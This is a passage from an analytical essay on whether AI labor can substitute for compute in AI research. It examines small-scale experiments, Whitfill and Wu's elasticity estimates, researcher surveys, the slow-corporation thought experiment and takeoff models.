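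Small tests can also overstate how much an idea helps. Sanderson and colleagues combined three techniques that they had classified as useful at every scale. The combination made the smaller model about 3.5 times as efficient to train but the larger one only 1.8 times. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the gains from separate tests of innovations predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, while the actual improvement from combining them was 7.9-fold. A laboratory therefore can't rely on small, separate tests of each idea to predict their combined gain.

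### How much compute past discoveries used

Past discoveries give some idea of how large experiments need to be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train the open models Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and estimates how much compute was used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The inventors of the Transformer trained all their models on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine of the innovations took almost no computation to test. Many of these nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns as well.

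These figures support Forethought's view that some routes to progress need little compute. But they leave out failed attempts, which may have used far more compute than the successes, and many of the later, larger tests that convinced developers to adopt an innovation. In 2017, the Transformer paper showed that the design worked well for translation but could not show how well it would work with thousands of times as much compute. Barnett's list also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

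None of the three ways of counting fits the trend over time perfectly. Leaving aside innovations that took almost no computation, the compute behind a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so experiments became almost 40% smaller each year relative to those models. This is evidence against the claim that finding new ideas takes near-frontier experiments. But the experiments still grew in absolute terms, even though better algorithms should have reduced the compute needed for a test at a fixed capability. Researchers may have needed larger tests, or may have used more compute simply because they had it. Barnett expects researchers would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier if compute were scarce.

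### Predicting large results from small runs

Gundlach and colleagues' own work shows how much small runs can reveal. They completed their final experiments in three days on eight old chips, and no training run used more than about 10^18 calculations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 2023 scale to which they extrapolated. Yet these runs clearly showed the Transformer's steeper slope. A single small test would have understated its advantage, but tests at several sizes showed that the advantage grew with scale.

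Abundant AI labor would help design each series, tune each model fairly and interpret the results, and much of this work takes more thought than compute. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won. A laboratory looking for the next Transformer would have to run a series for every serious candidate, and some candidates might look worse than existing designs at every size the laboratory had enough compute to test.

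The extrapolation is also imprecise. If the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's slopes changed by up to 25% in either direction, with performance at 10^16 calculations unchanged, the estimated total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better settings for the LSTM might also change its slope. More labor could reduce such errors, but confirming a prediction about large models eventually requires training one.

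Researchers have already made an important mistake by relying on small runs. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training text, and it recommended too little text. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the models used to derive the rule. The rule looked fine at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but the waste grew as developers applied it to larger models. A 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule, and Gundlach and colleagues credit this correction with a 3.7-fold gain in 2023.

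Even the simple filter for training text from the earlier example may not carry over to larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but becomes less useful as compute grows, until using all the text works best. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model designs and training data from 2019 to 2025 in small-scale tests. Better data made the larger difference, though Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on model design mattered much less. If the benefit of filtering does shrink with scale, small tests like these will overstate what better data contributes to the largest models.

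Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind today's reasoning models, may be even harder to study on small models, because a model learns from its successful attempts and a small one may succeed too rarely to learn much. Forethought thinks this method probably works better at larger scales but says the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's Claude agents had a similar problem when their method for supervising a stronger model did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

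How much these errors matter depends on what a laboratory uses its small tests for. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten is good enough to rank ideas whose gains differ a hundredfold, so the laboratory can save its large experiments for the few best candidates. The same estimate is too imprecise for choosing between two methods whose gains differ by 20%, or for deciding whether to commit the largest training run to an untested design. As AI researchers use up the ideas with obvious large gains, more of their decisions may require this greater precision, which would make it harder to keep shrinking experiments.

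## Estimating the elasticity from AI companies' spending

The first direct estimate of σ for AI research also depends on whether one counts raw compute or large, near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate was −0.10, which would make the two inputs almost perfect complements.

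### What a change in prices can reveal

Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so the growth in compute per employee should reveal σ. With H for human staff, the equation from the section on production functions becomes

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

The estimate of σ depends on whether companies spent a larger share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, which implies σ above 1, or a smaller share, which implies σ below 1. At σ = 2.58, a 10% fall in the price of compute relative to wages would raise the compute bill by 18% relative to payroll.

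A near-frontier experiment grows with the largest training run, so its price is proportional to r × K_train. If training compute quadruples in a year while the price of compute falls by a third, an experiment becomes 2.7 times as expensive. Putting this price into the same cost-minimization problem gives

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln K_train + constant

In Whitfill and Wu's data, the share of spending that went to compute rose. This could mean that compute and labor are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on whether the input companies were buying is measured as compute or as experiments. If compute was getting cheaper, companies bought disproportionately more of it, as they would with substitutes. If experiments were getting more expensive, companies spent more to avoid running short of them, as they would with complements.

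### The data

Each observation is one company in one year. The periods that Whitfill and Wu list for the four companies add up to 25 observations, though their regressions use 27. DeepMind accounts for more than a third of the 25, and DeepSeek for only two.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from sales or office staff. For training compute, they added up the figures in Epoch AI's list of notable models for each company and year, repeating the previous year's figure when a company released no major model. For the price of compute, they used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for how many calculations a dollar bought.

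Wages required more guesswork. DeepMind's accounts show staff costs for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu estimated salaries from job postings, visa records, news reports and websites such as Glassdoor, and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay. An error in that percentage matters only if the true percentage changed over time. It may have, because these companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, and OpenAI's shares are worth far more than they were in 2017. If total pay rose faster than salaries, relative wages rose more than the data show, and the true elasticity is lower than the estimate.

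That error would have to be enormous to overturn the raw-compute result by itself. Suppose the measured wage rose 100-fold relative to the price of compute over the period, but true wages at the end were three times the estimates. If everything changed at a steady rate, σ would fall only from 2.58 to about 2.1.

No company published its experimental compute. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu set experimental compute to a third of training compute for every company in every year. They call this their coarsest variable.

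### Two results and six sets of estimates

Each regression includes a separate constant for each company, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the estimate. The table shows the main results and the alternative versions. The ± figures are standard errors from simulations that also allow for errors in the data, except in the last row, where they are conventional standard errors.

| Version | Firm-years | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
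|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 ± 0.66 | −0.10 ± 0.42 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 ± 0.63 | −0.77 ± 0.57 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 ± 0.45 | −0.13 ± 0.42 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 ± 0.81 | −0.01 ± 0.42 |
| Different compute price | 27 | 0.89 ± 0.12 | −0.13 ± 0.16 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 ± 0.31 | 0.13 ± 0.38 |

The main near-frontier estimate of σ is negative, which the model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its 95% range extends up to about 0.7, the same as the upper figure for US manufacturing. The 95% range for the raw-compute estimate is roughly 1.3 to 3.9. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply very different results from automating research. With a compute share of one-half and a thousand times the labor, research effort would rise about 330-fold at the raw-compute estimate of σ = 2.58 and not at all at σ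 = 0.

The model assumes that AI assistance had not yet begun to add to the labor supply. Leaving out 2024 tests this assumption, and the results hardly change. They also hold for DeepMind alone, where nearly all the wage data come from company accounts.

The estimate for 2020 onward is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.63, which is compatible with a σ well below 1 and with one above 2. One reader of an early draft noticed that research compute per employee had grown only modestly since 2018. This weakens the evidence for either conclusion from recent years, which most resemble the present.

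### The estimate that falls below 1

One of Whitfill and Wu's tests puts σ for raw compute at 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies that labor and compute are complements. Its 95% range is about 0.65 to 1.13, so the result is consistent with either complements or substitutes. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless say that all their tests gave qualitatively similar results, with labor and compute as substitutes when they model raw compute and complements when they model near-frontier experiments.

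The paper describes this test only as a change in how it calculates compute prices. The figure matches a calculation the two economists had posted while discussing the draft online, so the published test probably uses the same method. In that calculation, doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the effective price of compute, and the economists assumed efficiency doubled every eight months. Relative prices therefore changed much more than rental rates suggest, which makes the same growth in compute per employee look like a weaker response to prices.

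However, the posted calculation adjusts only the price. If algorithms make each chip-hour worth more, they also increase the amount of effective compute that each employee has. The correct equation has algorithmic efficiency, A, on both sides:

ln(AK/H) = σ ln(wA/r) + constant

Adjusting the price alone cut the estimate by a factor of 2.9. If the variables grew steadily, that implies efficiency accounts for about 65% of the growth in the adjusted relative price. Adding efficiency to compute per employee as well then raises σ by 0.65, to about 1.5. The correction is rough, but its direction is clear, because when compute per employee grows faster than relative prices, adding the same growth to both brings their ratio closer to 1 without taking it below 1.

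So 0.89 is poor evidence that labor and compute are complements. It would also matter less than it seems to, because an explosion no longer depends on σ being above 1 if better algorithms make experiments cheaper as fast as they make labor cheaper. The test still shows that the estimate of 2.58 is fragile, since a different assumption about what companies get from a chip-hour moves it more than half of the way to the threshold.

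### The assumption of a constant third

The near-frontier result has a more serious problem. In the previous section, the number of near-frontier experiments was x × K/K_train. K is always a third of K_train in the data, so the number is always x/3, and DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI in 2024 are assigned the same number of experiments by construction. The regression should show how companies adjusted the number of experiments per employee, but only the number of employees changes.

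This becomes clearer if we replace K with K_train/3 and rearrange the equation:

ln H = −σ ln(w/r) + b ln K_train + constant

The estimate of σ now depends on how headcount moved with relative wages, holding training compute fixed. A value of −0.10 means that headcount rose by 0.1% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, which is hard to interpret as a choice between staff and experiments. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but this isn't good evidence for the estimate, because training compute is on both sides of the original equation.

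The model also requires b to equal σ. If both were −0.10, headcount would have fallen as training runs grew, but these companies expanded rapidly. The fitted b must therefore be positive, so the two coefficients imply different values of σ.

Suppose, in round numbers, that each year staff grows by 50%, training compute quadruples and the price of compute falls by a third relative to wages. An experiment then becomes 2.7 times as expensive relative to an employee, while the fixed number of experiments is shared among 50% more people. If both coefficients must agree, σ is about 0.4. In this example, labor and experiments are complements, but not close to perfect ones.

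The assumption of a constant third could account for the whole gap between the two main results. Companies release large models at irregular intervals, so their training compute rises in jumps. If their experimental compute actually grew smoothly at the same average rate, and staff and relative prices also changed steadily, training compute would not help explain compute per employee. The near-frontier regression would then give a σ of about 2.6, the same as with raw compute, even if experimental compute still averaged a third of training compute over the decade. The result of −0.10 depends on the assumption that experimental compute rose and fell with every training run.

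Whitfill and Wu acknowledge part of this in a footnote, writing that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" because it treats the number of experiments as constant.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI's experimental compute was a third of its training compute. If OpenAI spent only a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute budget on final training runs, as Epoch AI estimates, and the rest on experiments, its experimental compute was about nine times its training compute. The two figures may be compatible, because the budget that OpenAI labels as training could include many test runs and unreleased models. But the model of near-frontier experiments requires the ratio of experimental compute to the compute used in the largest runs, and Epoch AI's definition is closer to that.

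Another reader of the draft found a similar mismatch in the amounts. The method implied that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. The economists replied that an error of constant proportion only changes the constant in the equation. They are right, and the same is true if the ratio is nine instead of a third. Changes in the ratio within a company over time do distort the estimate, and nobody outside the companies has the data to measure them.

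Because experimental compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, the raw-compute regression measures how fast training compute per employee grew as compute became cheaper. Companies had other reasons to build larger models, mainly that they had discovered larger models worked better. Whitfill and Wu note that growth in training compute explains much of the variation in their data. If companies would have scaled up anyway, the estimate of 2.58 overstates how readily they replace labor with compute.

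The one-third assumption also undermines their main argument for choosing between the models. They argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes drastically. In the early draft they preferred the near-frontier version for this reason, though they warned that the logic was "far from airtight." The published paper is more neutral and adds that the raw-compute version has better data. But under the one-third assumption, any unexplained jump in measured experimental compute is also a jump in training compute, so adding training compute could change the estimate even if the raw-compute model were correct.

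### Slow hiring, lagged effects and reverse causation

The method assumes that each year a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute, at prices that don't depend on how much it buys. A reader of the draft doubted this. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. If so, a cost-minimizing Anthropic would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader thought the actual ratio was 0.28, about a ninth of that.

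The economists replied that the best available figures were OpenAI's 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, a ratio of 0.7. This reduces the discrepancy to less than a factor of four, but the estimate of the returns is still one person's guess, and the spending figures come from a different company.

Such a gap is plausible. A fast-growing company can train and manage only so many new employees at once, so its headcount lags behind what it would choose at current wages. It may also buy chips early, to serve customers or to have them ready when AI can do more of the research. Some compute arrives through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, at prices that may differ from published rental rates. If headcount fell further behind its intended level as compute became cheaper, compute per employee would rise for reasons unrelated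 to substitution, and the estimate of σ would be too high.

The economists accepted the general point and suggested controlling for the previous year's headcount. With 27 observations, several of them partly guesses, the control would leave little information to estimate σ.

Research methods may also affect wages. If AI researchers become more productive, companies will pay them more, and each researcher may also be able to make good use of more compute. Wages and compute per employee would then rise together even if no company had replaced labor with compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore used the general wage of skilled workers near each company as an instrument, a variable that should affect compute per employee only through relative prices.

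Using the instrument hardly changes the results, as the last row of the table shows. The instrument predicts relative prices well in the raw-compute version, with a test statistic of 125. In the near-frontier version, the statistic is 9.9, just below the value of 10 that economists traditionally require, which makes the near-frontier estimate less dependable.

A high score could still reflect shared trends. Skilled wages rose over the decade, compute became cheaper and training runs grew, so almost any variable that increased over time would predict the relative price. Local wages also can't account for the price of compute, the other half of the relative price. AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so their own demand affects that price.

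Even a perfect estimate for these years might not apply to automated research. In the discussion of the draft, the economists agreed that σ might change over time. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out. The drop in the estimate from 2.58 in the full sample to 1.49 since 2020 is consistent with a falling σ, but the standard errors are too large to distinguish it from chance. The data also don't distinguish employees by skill, so they can't be used to estimate how well smarter or faster researchers could replace compute.

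### How later work treats the estimates

In September 2026, Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and six other economists published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and cites no other estimate of how well labor replaces experimental compute. The economists say that, apart from the quality of the data, it is unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow. The two models differ on this question, and the regressions required assuming an answer to it.

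Tadepalli cites the result as evidence that experimental compute may be a strong complement to labor, but leaves that role of compute to future research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It says the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. That claim is too strong. A low σ would have this consequence, but data built with a constant number of experiments can't show that σ is low.

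*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), a later paper co-authored by Whitfill, projects how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI systems' progress to longer software tasks, and finds substantial delays in some cases. It offers limited experimental evidence for its theory that progress depends on compute growth. But a slowdown in compute growth is different from a large increase in labor with compute held fixed, so the paper doesn't supply the missing estimate of σ.

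### Assigning compute at random

Most of these problems arise because companies choose their own staff and compute, and an experiment could remove that choice. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose assigning researchers compute budgets at random and comparing how much they improve the algorithms. Teams with more compute would then differ from the others only by chance, so neither their talent nor their confidence in an idea could explain a better result.

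They also propose testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. This would address the choice between raw compute and near-frontier experiments, which more data on company spending cannot settle on its own. A third set of experiments would distinguish gains due to better training data from gains due to better algorithms.

Randomizing only compute budgets would show how much compute matters at the current mix of inputs. Estimating σ requires varying labor too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both, and point out that AI labor would be a cheaper substitute for human researchers. Using AI would also allow much larger differences in labor between teams, which are necessary because doubling labor barely distinguishes one σ from another. With a compute share of one-half, a hundred times the labor would double research effort if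 σ is 0.5 and raise it 30-fold if σ is 2.

Such a trial would need some groups with more labor and others with more labor and compute. A hundred agents may achieve little because they lack compute or because they duplicate each other's work, and adding compute in proportion would help distinguish these causes. The result would apply to the agents in the trial, whose judgment may be worse than that of future systems.

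A few 2026 studies of AI agents come close to this design. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recorded how much of a compute budget coding agents used. Among runs by the same agent and model, those that used more compute tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. But the agents decided how much to use, and an agent may continue because its search is going well. This is the reverse causation problem again, though here an experimenter could remove it by assigning the amount of compute. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget still completed all 40 of their counted experiments, by choosing methods that needed less compute.

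*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) changed the hardware directly, rerunning eight research tasks with OpenAI's Codex agent on much faster chips, with three trials of each. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that poor experiment design, not a lack of compute, held the agent back. The agent resembles Bob, the slow researcher with more chips than he can use. The finding suggests that compute had a low share, γ, in the agent's work, but it doesn't show what would happen if good research labor became abundant.

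*MLS-Bench* (2026) let agents divide a compute budget between small and large tests. Across five tasks in training language models, they generally got worse results this way than with a fixed schedule of full-sized runs. Of the five models, only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and did worse. The test measures the skill that the case for substitution depends on, getting reliable answers from small experiments. These agents lacked it, though newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

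None of these studies varied labor and compute independently, so none yields a value for σ. Whitfill and Wu wrote in 2025 that they planned to run randomized trials. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the matter completely, partly because the model used to interpret them may be wrong. Cost is another obstacle, because testing whether an innovation still works at the largest scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations other than the AI companies can afford.

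## What researchers say they could do with more talent or less compute

Without a randomized trial, forecasters have asked AI researchers how much faster research would go with better colleagues or far more of them, and how much slower it would go with less compute. Most of the answers come from a handful of people and concern situations none of them has experienced.

### If everyone were as good as the best researcher

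AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. To support it, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, surveyed eight friends who were working or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers, and they report only the median.

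Forethought cites this sixfold gain when it raises its estimate of ρ. But the gain is measured from a company of median researchers, and real companies already employ some of the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that going from today's mix of researchers to only the best would capture half of the gain in logarithmic terms, which is a factor of 2.5. That is well below the ceiling of five at σ = 0.7 and a compute share of one-half, so the survey is consistent with the manufacturing estimate.

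It doesn't support that estimate either, because nobody knows how many average researchers a top researcher is worth. A 2.5-fold gain is consistent with σ = 0.7 if a top researcher is worth about twelve average ones, and with Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) if a top researcher is worth about six.

The same respondents estimated the effect of research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Their median estimate was 3.25 times, so taste accounts for more than half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Since better judgment can raise the speed ceiling, the survey is stronger evidence that the quality of labor matters than that labor can replace compute.

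### With a tenth of the compute

Asking about less compute is an indirect way of asking about more labor. With constant returns to scale,

F(K, 30L) = 30 × F(K/30, L)

Researchers who work thirty times faster on the same chips have a thirtieth of the compute per working hour. If that shortage cuts their progress per working hour to a quarter, they still progress 7.5 times as fast in calendar time. Most researchers have had to wait for chips, so they may find the question about less compute easier to answer than the one about more talent.

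Kokotajlo and Lifland use two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, about a quarter of respondents thought ten times the compute would speed up their research by less than 20%, and more than a third thought it would more than double their speed. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times their current speed. Six AI safety researchers answered a similar question on Slack, and their median was 1.18 times. With a tenth of their compute, they expected to work at a median of 60% of their current speed, with answers ranging from 20% to 100%.

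Safety research often needs little compute, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a compute cut would slow researchers at the leading companies more, leaving them only 40% of their speed with a tenth of the compute. They then extrapolate to a thirtieth of the compute and get 22%, although their formula gives 26%. The formula applies the same proportional slowdown to each tenfold cut, which is correct only under Cobb–Douglas, so they are assuming a σ of 1 instead of estimating it.

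The 40% figure can't determine σ by itself. The table shows the value of ρ it implies for different compute shares.

| Compute share γ | Implied ρ | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 0.67 | 1 | infinite (perfect substitutes) |

In the last row, ρ is 1, so research effort is a weighted sum of the inputs. Compute has a weight of two-thirds and falls to 0.1, while labor has a weight of one-third and stays at 1, which gives 0.4. If compute matters a great deal at the margin, as company spending suggests, then keeping 40% of research speed after losing 90% of compute is a remarkably good result.

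A second answer from the same people removes the need to assume γ. Under Cobb–Douglas, if ten times the compute makes research 1.18 times as fast, a tenth should leave 85% of the speed. The Slack group's median was 60%, so losing compute hurts more than gaining it helps, as with complements. Putting both medians into the CES function and eliminating γ gives

10^(−ρ) = (0.6^ρ − 1) / (1 − 1.18^ρ)

The solution is a ρ of about −0.58 (a σ of 0.63) and a compute share of only 0.12. That σ is in the middle of the range for US manufacturing, yet the speed ceiling is about 38, higher than the 32 that Forethought calculates for ρ = −0.2. With ρ still at −0.58 but a compute share of one-half, the ceiling would be 3.3. We therefore can't use the poll to estimate the ceiling at a company whose research needs more compute.

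We could instead combine the 40% guess with the Twitter poll. If ten times the compute makes research 1.5 times as fast, ρ is −0.5 and the ceiling is 14. If it makes research twice as fast, ρ is −0.19 and the ceiling is about 290. Both answers are compatible with the poll's median, and few people could say confidently which better describes their own work.

### The slow corporation

People may find it easier to imagine a worse company than a superhuman one. Greenblatt and Lifland use this idea in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), a thought experiment about three imaginary companies. It is a more detailed version of the comparison between OpenAI and a slower rival described earlier.

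| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (chips × years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

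AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think fifty times faster than people, so they get fifty years of working time in one calendar year. The number of chips changes to keep total compute the same. Readers are supposed to ignore any advantage from running a single experiment for decades and any difficulty in using 500 million chips at once.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should be at least about ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty. The number of staff grows by a larger factor from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp than from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, to make up for large teams working together less efficiently. After this adjustment, and ignoring differences in staff quality, effective labor grows by a factor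 of roughly 155 in each step.

Equal steps in both directions imply a σ of 1, as in the comparison with OpenAI's slower rival. The table shows the CES function's results for a 155-fold change in labor with a compute share of one-half.

| σ | SlowCorp is slower than NormalCorp by | AutomatedCorp is faster than NormalCorp by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40× | 3.9× |
| 0.83 | 23× | 6.8× |
| 1 | 12× | 12× |
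| 2 | 3.4× | 45× |

A tenfold slowdown and a twentyfold speed-up would put σ at about 1.1, though the tenfold figure was a minimum. A skeptic who believes σ is 0.7 can reply that SlowCorp would be drastically slowed and AutomatedCorp would be only four times as fast. That reply is consistent, so the thought experiment doesn't refute the skeptic, but the skeptic must then explain why returns to labor should fall so sharply just above the level of today's companies.

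One explanation is that today's companies keep staff and chips roughly in balance, and a large change in either upsets that balance. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, partly because research compute has grown enormously since AlexNet and partly because companies can't just pay for staff who think faster. They also imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do but think fifty times more slowly. The aliens could run the same thought experiment with themselves as NormalCorp, and unless we know that our position is special, we should expect to gain as much from a speedup as they would.

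But the aliens, like Bob, could find out that their position was different, because extra chips would be almost useless to them. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a direct analysis of how labor and compute interact could break the symmetry, but they doubt that anyone could do such an analysis reliably without experiments.

Readers of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also argued that today's methods would be hopeless at using SlowCorp's 625,000 chips per researcher. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated much more of its testing and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than intuition first suggests. This company is the fairer comparison because AutomatedCorp would have decades of working time to adapt. If the two steps are equal, a smaller slowdown would also mean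 a smaller predicted speed-up.

Another reader objected that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, not compute. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could plan a much smaller final training run and do many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would give up about three orders of magnitude of training compute, or a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That would be worthwhile if research became twenty times as fast, but not if it became only four times as fast.

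### Nine hundred times the labor

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) conducted interviews on behalf of Epoch AI, asking researchers which parts of their work AI would take over first. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most expected a significant acceleration if AI could solve existing tests of engineering skill. This suggests that coding labor will become abundant first, but coding is less useful for saving compute than good judgment about what to test.

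Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about full automation with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine thirty AI copies of every employee, each thinking thirty times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent pace, and the copies would run on additional chips. The researchers then estimated how long a given number of years' normal progress would take.

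| Researcher | Normal progress, and the time it would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5×; 2 to 2.5×; 3× |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20× |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10×; 2.5 to 3.3× |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3×; 5 to 10× |

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of jobs was already waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much better thinking could help. One argued that good researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as the noise in the results allows. Another thought a few experiments were worth far more than the rest, so AI researchers might gain a lot by picking more of those.

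These answers concern all AI progress, about half of which Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute to larger training runs. If that half continued at its normal pace, an overall speed-up of 1.5 would require algorithmic progress to double, and a speed-up of 20 would require it to become 39 times as fast. With 900 times the labor and a compute share of one-half, the doubling implies a σ of 0.5 and the 39-fold increase a σ of about 1.05. The five people's answers therefore range from implying that more labor could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress to implying that it could raise the pace without limit.

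Even this translation treats every limit as a shortage of compute. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speed-up for the first three years' worth of progress but only about a twofold speed-up for the next seven years' worth. That drop could also mean that ideas get harder to find. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time.

The researchers' answers are also inconsistent. When they separately estimated the gains from fewer bugs, better experiment design and other improvements, the product was usually much larger than their estimate of the overall gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate an average gain of 14 times from the separate estimates, compared with 5 times from the direct ones. The improvements may overlap, since reducing bugs in an experiment doesn't help if better design has made that experiment unnecessary.

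METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, suspects that people asked how much value AI adds to their work often estimate how much faster it makes them instead, which usually gives a higher number. For example, an AI tool might build a data dashboard in a fraction of the usual time for a project that hardly needs one.

These sources are also less independent than they appear. Forethought recruited its interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks they represent people who expect fairly fast progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends, then used Forethought's interviews as one of three methods for estimating how much AI researchers as good as the best humans would speed up algorithmic progress. Two of the methods agreed on a speedup of about 25 times, partly because both multiply by the same factor of 2.5 from the survey of friends, though Kokotajlo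 and Lifland found the agreement surprising. The third method, based on a list of separate gains, gave 417 times, which they rejected as too high.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study in which people gave probabilities instead of speed-ups. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting AI progress, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

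The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. Without one, and if algorithms normally supply half of the growth, a threefold acceleration would require algorithmic progress to become five times as fast. That is the speed ceiling when σ is 0.7 and the compute share is one-half. If those values are right and experiments don't come to need less compute, a threefold acceleration is almost impossible however good AI researchers become.

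The participants also gave probabilities for scenarios in which AI had reached certain levels of skill. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. So the experts apparently didn't expect a shortage of compute to keep the gain from full automation below threefold.

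The skeptics may have been thinking of compute, ideas getting harder to find, or the short time left before 2029. METR calls the results only suggestive. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some seem to have understood the definitions differently.

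## How takeoff models build the assumption in

"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from doing part of the research to far surpassing people at it. Anyone who models takeoff must decide how labor and compute combine. Some modelers state an elasticity explicitly, while others build one in through how they extrapolate from surveys or past data. This choice often matters more than the parameters they discuss at length.

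### Models built from tasks

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the more capable system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. He then simulated how quickly the world would reach that level if AI sped up its own development along the way.

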